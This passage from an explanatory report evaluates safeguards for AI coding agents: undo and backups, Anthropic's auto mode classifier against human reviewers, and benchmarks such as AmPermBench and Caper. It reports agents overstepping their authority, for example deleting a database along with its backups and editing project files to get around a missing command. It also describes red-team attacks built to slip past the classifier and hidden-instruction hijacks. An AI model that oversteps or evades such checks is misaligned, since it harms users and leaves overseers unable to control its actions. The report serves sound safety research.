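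Hiding the orders but keeping them recoverable would probably work better than delaying the deletion. While a deletion waits in a queue, every order is still visible, so nobody has a new reason to question it. Once the orders are hidden, an employee who looks one up for a warranty claim will notice that it's missing and can still restore it. A delay is more useful when the action can't be reversed, as with an email to a customer. It gives the sender a chance to reconsider, but someone has to notice the mistake before the delay ends.

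Neither approach works for everything. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rolling back an agent's actions may be ineffective, or impossible if the actions are irreversible. For example, a company can restore a deleted file but can't undo the leak of a password. Other systems may also have acted on a change before anyone reverses it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person has no meaningful control if they step in after the change that matters. A leak can happen a fraction of a second after approval.

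The ability to undo actions also needs protection from the agent, since the command that wiped the DataTalks.Club database deleted its automated backups too. A useful backup is one that the agent can't delete with the permissions it has for the task.

### Ranking the remedies by evidence

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they reduce mistaken approvals or the resulting harm, strongest first. It leaves out binding, which prevents a different failure. The studies measured different things, so the order is a judgement.

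| Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Show the exact action, the user's restriction and the recorded history | Mistaken approvals of agents' actions fell from 55% to 33% | Only 20 people per screen, and decisions took more than twice as long |
| Add an independent second reviewer | Errors caught in a randomised simulation rose from 66% to 78% | Routine double checks are rarely independent |
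| Make people think before they see advice | Right answers despite wrong advice rose from 8% to 27% | Other experiments found little or no benefit |
| Connect the recorded facts in a summary | Mistaken approvals fell from 33% to 24% | The difference could be chance, and a wrong summary could mislead |
| Plant test requests | Rarity makes people miss targets in visual search | No trial with approval of agents' actions |
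| Approve plans | Users refuse 39% of plans | No data on whether the refusals are right |
| Delay or undo actions | No direct measurement | Can't reverse a leak |

A remedy low in the table can still be useful. Undo is last because nobody has measured its effect, but a tested backup of the shop's database would clearly limit the damage from a mistaken deletion, without adding to the reviewer's work. Wang and colleagues argue that none of the five kinds of user-facing protection they examined provides a strong guarantee with little effort from the user. Several of the better-supported remedies likewise take more of the reviewer's time with every request. A company can therefore use backups for every deletion and save the fuller screens and second reviewers for actions it can't reverse.

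## Do automated checks do better than human reviewers?

A company can also have a program handle most approvals instead of people. Anthropic's auto mode did far better than paid testers on plainly dangerous commands. It has done much worse in tests where the danger depended on what the user meant or on code that the command triggered.

### How a classifier screens an action

Auto mode relies on a classifier, a model that decides whether a proposed action may run. In the design Anthropic described for Claude Code, file reads and searches skip the classifier because they change nothing. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip it, because a programmer can review and reverse them later. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions.

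The classifier starts with a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the model reasons through the case before it decides. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 ordinary actions and on the 52 real cases of overstepping described earlier. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overstepping cases. Adding the slower step cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 overstepping cases, the true miss rate for the two steps together could be from about 9% to 30%.

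These two rates give a d′ of about 3.6, twice the highest d′ for people in the experiments on approving agents' actions. But this comparison overstates the classifier's advantage, because most of the 10,000 ordinary actions were probably easy to recognise as harmless.

The classifier follows more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as mass deletions and attempts to switch off logging. It also compares each action with the user's request. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to grant a role with full administrative control.

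When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the session if no user is present. Users can also write rules that require a prompt before certain actions. Without such a rule, users mostly hear about actions the classifier blocked, and any action it wrongly allows runs without a prompt.

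### What a person would have added

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 937 (89%), while testers refused 143 (14%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Both allowed 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
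| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only 5% of the harmful commands that auto mode missed, so having a tester check every command auto mode allowed would have raised the share of harmful commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers approved 800 of the 937 blocked commands, so letting them overrule the blocks would have left only 137 of the 1,053 commands blocked. A system that requires approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped at least 937.

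Both calculations assume that people would answer the same way if the two checks ran in sequence. Anthropic compared the checks but did not test them in sequence. People may look less closely at a command if they know a program has already passed it. They may look more closely if they see a warning and a reason for the block, as clinicians seemed to do with rarer and more specific drug alerts.

The experiment suited the classifier, because a clearly dangerous command is likely to match one of its rules. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions. The testers set a low standard for comparison. Anthropic says switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Its comparison of flagged sessions also favoured auto mode, but users had chosen their own mode.

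### Attacks designed to get past the check

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks looking for ways past auto mode. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave auto mode's classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

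The result on unseen attacks is good evidence that the changes did more than fix failures on known examples. It doesn't show how often auto mode misses ordinary mistakes, because Apollo designed the attacks to be more malicious than anything Claude would normally do.

Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 scenarios in which hidden instructions were meant to hijack an agent. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks and the classifier had few left to block. An automatic reviewer made a larger difference in OpenAI's Codex, where it cut the success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%.

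### Why another test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a far worse result for auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for routine maintenance, many deliberately vague. One reads, "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each request covers certain jobs, files or services, and the agent must not touch similar ones beside them.

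The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142.

| Task | Wrong actions allowed | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel computing jobs | 17 of 32 (53%) | 6 of 57 (11%) |
| Delete old code branches | 17 of 22 (77%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Restart services | 3 of 4 (75%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Delete old stored files | 78 of 84 (93%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
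| All | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Overall, auto mode blocked 19% of the wrong actions and 20% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about zero. It could tell them apart to some extent when the task was cancelling jobs (d′ of about 1.2).

Part of the 81% comes from actions the classifier never screened. The agent made 93 of its changes by editing files inside the project, and 51 were wrong. Nearly all of the 51 came from the task of deleting stored files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the project file that listed the stored files. The set-up probably exaggerates the problem, since in many companies removing a line from such a list would not delete anything, although in others a project file does control live systems.

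Leaving out the unscreened edits lowers the miss rate only to 70% (64 of 91), so most of the gap with Anthropic's 17% must have another cause. The most likely cause is the type of task. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work in which an agent had overstepped, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put forbidden targets next to permitted ones. The classifier may need the list of jobs that the agent looked up in order to tell whose job the agent is about to cancel, but Anthropic withholds that list from it to guard against hidden instructions. For this reason, Ji and colleagues warn that their rate and Anthropic's aren't directly comparable.

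Ji and colleagues ran their test in April 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model that Anthropic's classifier used when it missed 17%, so the model version doesn't explain the gap. Newer versions may do better on AmPermBench. Anthropic now uses Sonnet 5 for the classifier by default and has added checks, such as looking for unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

Ji and colleagues used another Claude model to label the actions as authorised or not, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The researchers didn't test human reviewers on the same requests. Users would at least have known which jobs were theirs, but the approval experiments suggest that many would still have clicked "allow".

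### Judging effects instead of commands

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later tested auto mode using Sonnet 5 and everyday tasks such as adjusting a rent payment. The test presented auto mode with actions that each task didn't require, from reading the wrong file to sending money to a stranger. Auto mode allowed 30% of these actions, weighted by potential harm, while four other protection systems allowed between 8% and 13%.

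However, auto mode refused at most 2.5% of the actions that a task permitted, while the other systems refused between 5% and 40% of them. Some of auto mode's extra leniency therefore reflects a choice to interrupt the agent less often, rather than a poorer ability to detect harmful actions. Its classifier also looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or reach outside the user's environment, not for every action that is unnecessary to the task.

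No threshold can solve the problem when a command's text doesn't reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a common command for removing temporary files. What it deletes depends on instructions stored in the project, so it removes only the temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another.

The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection. It then gives a model a short report of what changed, which files the command read and where the command tried to connect. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

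Wu and colleagues tested a reviewing model on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deleted or overwrote a file, and on a twin of each task with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When the model had the whole conversation but no report of the tool's effects, 18% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked 62% of the harmless twins. With the report, 8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked 1% of the harmless twins. The same model made both sets of decisions, so the improvement came from better evidence.

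Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on these tasks, and 63% ended in harm. They used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so we can't infer much from this figure about how Anthropic's own classifier would do. But when they replaced auto mode's check with Caper and kept the same reviewing model, the share fell to 7%.

Caper adds about three seconds to a typical decision. It can't reverse anything that leaves the isolated copy, and malicious code could run harmlessly during the trial and cause damage later.

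### Should AI replace human code review?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI agents should take over most reviews of code changes. The argument starts from the time human review takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and a change may wait a day or more for review. As agents write more code, the queue grows and reviewers have less time for each change. They then approve code because it looks right and passes its tests, which gives a false sense of safety.

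Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change before it is merged. People would step in only when the agent was unsure or the change was risky. They would still decide on major design choices and on code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible.

The criticism of human review fits the evidence that people rubber-stamp approvals and have trouble finding hidden defects. The case for replacing human review with automated checks is weaker. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies partly on agents' success at fixing reported software problems, where a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed such tests. An agent can also be good at writing fixes without being good at finding problems in fixes written by others.

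Monperrus also calls agent reviews "deterministic", meaning the same change always gets the same verdict. But Sharma and colleagues found that asking the same questions again could shift protection systems' scores.

One objection to AI review is that if the same family of models writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may miss flaws that the family tends to produce. Monperrus acknowledges this risk for security flaws and suggests checking for them with specialised models. For missed defects in general, Monperrus suggests using several reviewers built on different models and requiring all of them to approve. This helps only if the reviewers make different errors, and Monperrus gives no figures on how much their errors overlap. Requiring unanimous approval would also block more changes that are sound. AI reviewers can be swayed by presentation too, for example by instructions hidden in a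 code comment.

A harder problem is that some requirements are known only to the user. Monperrus would leave changes to people when their correctness depends on something no agent has been told. But someone has to recognise those changes first, and an agent that doesn't know about a requirement has no reason to flag the change. Single commands have the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of maintenance tasks, found that agents given vague instructions repeatedly acted on the wrong target or went beyond what the user intended.

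Removing the human reviewer can also leave nobody responsible when a change causes harm. Monperrus replies that ethical problems are better caught when people set a program's requirements or monitor it after release. That may prevent some harm, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular change. Human approval doesn't always settle this either, as the agent-submitted approvals at Bashi AI showed. A company could instead make one person responsible for everything an agent merges, as long as that person can restrict or stop the agent.

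### Which decisions suit which reviewer

Some actions shouldn't depend on anyone's judgement in the moment. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode is meant never to approve sending a company's code or passwords to outsiders. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, similarly ban commands that delete whole folders, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026).

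Software reviews the large volume of routine commands better than people do. It can check all of them without tiring, and it works best when it can check a command's effects as well as its text. Human review of these commands adds little, since people rarely catch what the software misses.

Decisions that depend on the user's wishes should go to the user, preferably as a specific question. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action, such as by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. Software could ask the user in these cases. Ji and colleagues similarly suggest asking for confirmation of high-risk actions instead of blocking them. However, auto mode currently encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

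A system could ask users for approval without prompting them as often as before. If it asked only about the requests that Anthropic's quick check flags, the programmer with 200 requests a day would see about 17. Roughly one in 90 of those would be wrong, compared with one in 1,000 before. But fewer prompts don't guarantee good answers. In Yan's study, a model passed every overreach action to the user, and people still approved 46% of them.

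Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. The testers' poor results don't necessarily contradict this advice, because it is for someone who knows the system and has chosen to check a few dangerous actions, and Anthropic's experiment didn't test reviewers like that.

Some experienced users already work this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each step by hand when an agent is changing live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he says. Engineers at Nuro and the healthcare company Garner Health also keep control of messages to other people. These examples come from customer stories published by Anthropic, which show how some people divide the work but don't establish whether doing so prevents harm.

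When an action could do lasting damage, it is safest to require approval from both the software and a person, with neither able to overrule the other. The shop's software could block any deletion that includes orders from 2019 or later. The employee would then only need to decide whether the shop still needs the older orders.
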